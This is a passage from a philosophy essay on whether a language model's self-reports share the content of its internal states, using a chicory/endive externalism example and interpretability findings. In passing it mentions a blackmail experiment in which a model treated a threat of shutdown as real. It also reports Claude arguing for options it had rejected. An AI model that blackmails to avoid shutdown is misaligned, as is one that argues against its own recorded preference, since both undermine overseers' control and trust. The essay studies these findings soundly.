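Suppose a developer trains a model on British texts, in which "chicory" names the pale plant that Americans call endive. An American asks it for a bitter leaf to go with blue cheese, and then asks which leaf it was representing when it chose. It answers, "I was representing chicory." Americans use "chicory" for a different plant, which has curly green leaves.

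If externalism is true, the inner state is about the pale plant, because the texts that formed it were about that plant. One American question should not change this. In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Jackman argues that an American's concept of chicory does not change just because she is in England, even if she would accept an English speaker's correction, since she might accept it only because she doesn't realise that usage differs. Her concept might change if she talked about chicory a good deal in England and not at all back home. By the same reasoning, further training on American texts might change what the model's representation is about, but a single conversation is very unlikely to.

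If the model's self-ascription reuses that same representation, then inside the model the self-ascription and the thought it describes cannot be about different plants. But the user reads a printed word, which in American English names the curly plant. Read that way, the sentence is false, even though the model has not confused two plants.

A defender of the model could say that it is using British English. When a Londoner in Chicago says "I'm thinking about chicory", her judgment about her thought is correct, and any mistake is her listener's. That seems right about her, because her words express a judgment she has already made. The same defence works for the model only if something inside it represents the pale plant *as what it was representing*. Otherwise the printed sentence is the only self-ascription, and public usage is the obvious source of its content, though the user is misled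 about the plant in either case.

**Under readout**, a mismatch can arise earlier. Suppose the developer later used conversations with Americans to train the model to describe its states, and the readout representation formed during that training. The pale-plant representation activates the readout representation, but the readout representation's history connects it with the curly plant. Whether the readout representation is about the pale plant depends on whether its content comes from what activates it on this occasion or from its training. Gibbons left that kind of question open, and the answer determines whether the model has misidentified its own state.

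If the report is a separate description of the state, the model might print "chicory" only because the user's question mentioned it. The word would then have its American meaning, with no connection to the inner state. If the user had mentioned endive instead, the model might have printed "endive" and been right by luck. So a report can match a state's content without sharing its vehicle.

| | Reuse | Readout | Separate description |
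|---|---|---|---|
| Inner state | Pale plant | Pale plant | Pale plant |
| Self-ascription inside the model, if it has one | Pale plant | Pale plant if the cause fixes its content, curly plant if its training does | Whatever its own source was about |
| Printed "chicory", by American usage | Curly plant | Curly plant | Curly plant |
| Where a mismatch can arise | In the last step into words | In the readout or the last step | Anywhere |

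Real models have read both dialects, so a good one would probably print "endive" for an American. There is evidence that models choose words in a separate, later step. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small". In the middle layers, the J-lens listed the English word "big", along with "Chinese", and the model answered with the Chinese character for "big". When they swapped the English vectors for "big" and "long", it answered with the character for "long". A representation aligned with English supplied the content, and later processing put it into Chinese.

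If a model misclassified an American as British, its only resulting error could be at that later step. It would represent the right plant and reuse that representation, but still print the wrong word. Burge's thinker can also mislead a listener by using the wrong word, but he can judge what he is thinking without first putting it into a public word.

### Active concepts and whole thoughts

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same concepts, so a list of active concepts might not distinguish them. Chalmers gives a more alarming pair that such a list might also fail to distinguish, "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". The J-lens produces this kind of list, and most of the evidence for reuse concerns single items on it, such as a spider, a sport or a language. That evidence supports reports like "I was representing a spider" much better than reports like "I was representing that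 *p*".

A cogito-like judgment has no such gap, if Burge is right about containment. Oscar cannot judge that he is thinking that the dog bit the man without thinking that whole thought, with the dog doing the biting. Reusing the same concepts would not be enough, as the Romeo and Juliet example showed.

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that meant the same ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a version with the roles reversed ("the author saved the lawyer"). In all four models they tested, the reversed sentence produced activations closer to the original's than the passive one did. People, however, rated the passive sentence as more similar to the original.

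The overall comparison might have missed a small component of the activations that recorded the roles. Denning and colleagues looked for one in a second experiment, with a wider range of sentence structures, and found little sign of it. Some attention heads in BERT, one of the smaller models, did track the roles reliably. The largest of the four models had only 8 billion parameters, and all of them had learned only to predict words, so the results are a poor guide to current systems. But they do show that a model can represent a sentence's concepts much more strongly than their arrangement.

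A larger model, Qwen3-32B, kept better track, but it stored the current and previous characters' traits in different formats. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave it descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience. While the model was reading about one character, the researchers could recover both that character's trait and the previous character's from its activations. The direction for "this character is brave" had almost nothing in common with the direction for "the previous character is brave".

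The model used the second format to work out who came after whom, and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. It did not use that format to answer direct questions such as "Is anyone in the story tall?", although the format contained the answer. So a model's reports may draw on only some of its records of who has which trait.

This restriction may explain why many models fail a simple puzzle. Bogdan and Lindsey told them, "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks," and asked what Bob prepares. The answer is drinks. Open-weight models scored near chance on such questions, and GPT-4o also struggled, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them. A model that answers "food" has combined concepts from the text wrongly. A self-report could likewise reuse the right concepts and still ascribe the wrong thought.

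Researchers have also found traces of the combinations themselves. Chalmers describes a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues that looks for names and countries in a model's activations, then checks which of them share values in a "binding subspace". The method can then produce whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a subspace of this kind that keeps its overall structure when researchers disturb the text, and suggests using it to monitor what a model represents.

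So models do represent some simple propositions, but replacing one concept with another cannot show whether their self-reports draw on the same combinations of concepts. To test that, an experimenter would have to swap the roles of the dog and the man while keeping both concepts active, and see whether the model's report changed along with its other answers.

### Asserting, supposing and merely processing

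A model that represents the dog as biting the man may be treating this as true, supposing it for the sake of argument, or processing a sentence that someone else wrote. For people too, a self-report that contains a thought doesn't guarantee that they have the attitude they report toward it, unless that attitude is only thinking in Burge's weak sense. But people have other ways to get the attitude right. They can make up their minds about a question, and, if Antonia Peacocke is right, someone who judges intentionally is aware of judging rather than imagining. A model would need some internal difference between asserting and supposing, and its reports would have to depend on that difference.

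The presence of a concept doesn't by itself establish a state's content. The J-lens often lists a concept even after the model is told not to think about it. Gurnee and colleagues also cite research in which the same directions encode an emotion whether the text attributes it to the user, a character or the AI assistant, so an active representation of fear doesn't show who is supposed to be afraid.

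One of their own experiments found something closer to an attitude. They showed the model a series of past choices between A and B, told it that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but the J-lens strongly showed only the one that fit the outcome. When the researchers swapped the two strategies' vectors, the model's choice flipped. The J-space therefore distinguished the plan the model was about to follow from an option the prompt had only mentioned, which is roughly the difference between intending and considering.

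Words about the status of a content may also act as markers. When the model played one of 40 characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" were often prominent just before its reply, but not when it answered as Claude. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such words may tag other representations as imagined, fake or dangerous. The blackmail experiment gives this some support, because without the vectors for such words the model's reasoning treated the threat of shutdown as real, as if it had gone from supposing the story to believing it. (Nanda's simpler explanation would also account for this.)

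The problem of arrangement also applies to these markers. If "fictional" and "shutdown" are both on the list, it doesn't follow that the model represents the *shutdown* as fictional.

A model's words can also fail to express an attitude that its activations seem to record. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of goals, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, and then wrote the rejected option into its reply. The word "BUT" became much more prominent in the J-lens than when they wrote in the preferred option or a factual error. Yet in 88 per cent of cases, Claude went on to argue for the option it had rejected, so a reader who took the argument as a statement of its preference would have been misled. If "BUT" marked an objection, Claude had a representation of the right kind to report but did not report it.

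### One concept at several layers

A report might get both content and attitude right and still describe the wrong stage of processing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the J-lens's list, 21 reached the top first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only near the end. A vector for "forty-two" in the middle layers can therefore be a step in a calculation, whereas one in the last few layers, which they call "motor" layers, may do little more than make the model more likely to output that word.

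Sometimes a representation's content is unsettled at first. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a country's name in the input with a numerical blend of two countries' names. In the early layers, the activations changed gradually as the researchers adjusted the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, the activations settled close to those for one country or the other. If the model reported that it had been representing France, the report could be right about the later layers but wrong about the earlier ones.

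Burge's thinker avoids this problem because he thinks the thought and ascribes it to himself in a single act, which leaves no time for the concept to change its role. People could face a version of the problem on Macdonald's two-state account. The evidence for models is mixed, because saying "France" and avoiding the word relied on partly different layers. This gap seems less serious than the others, because in most cases the vectors concern the same country throughout and only their role changes. Still, an experimenter who claims reuse has to say at which layers it occurs.

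### If models have no such content

Some philosophers would reject the chicory example. Chalmers discusses the objection that AI systems have no beliefs or other attitudes because they lack consciousness, understanding or minds. He replies that researchers can use a broader notion of attitudes, under which even a thermostat has a goal and represents the temperature. A narrower objection is that a model trained only on text has never encountered either plant, so nothing connects its representation with one rather than the other.

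That objection is weaker than it seems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many externalists find it plausible that a person could acquire the concept of water from other speakers without ever encountering water. Similarly, many people know about chicory only from reading. It is harder to say whether a model can belong to a linguistic community as a reader does. A reader is usually willing to let a grocer correct her about what chicory is, but it is unclear what would count as the same willingness in a model.

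If nothing outside a model fixes the content of its states, they might still have narrow content. Chalmers thinks this may be enough for many purposes, and suggests replacing "water" with descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". The British model's state would then be about something like "the bitter leaf that people call chicory". A report that reused the state would inherit that content, and only the printed word would point to one plant rather than the other.

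If models have no content of any kind, a report has nothing to inherit, and Burge's argument does not apply to them. But people would still take the report to mean something, and they would still need to know whether it would have been different if the activations behind the model's answer had been different.
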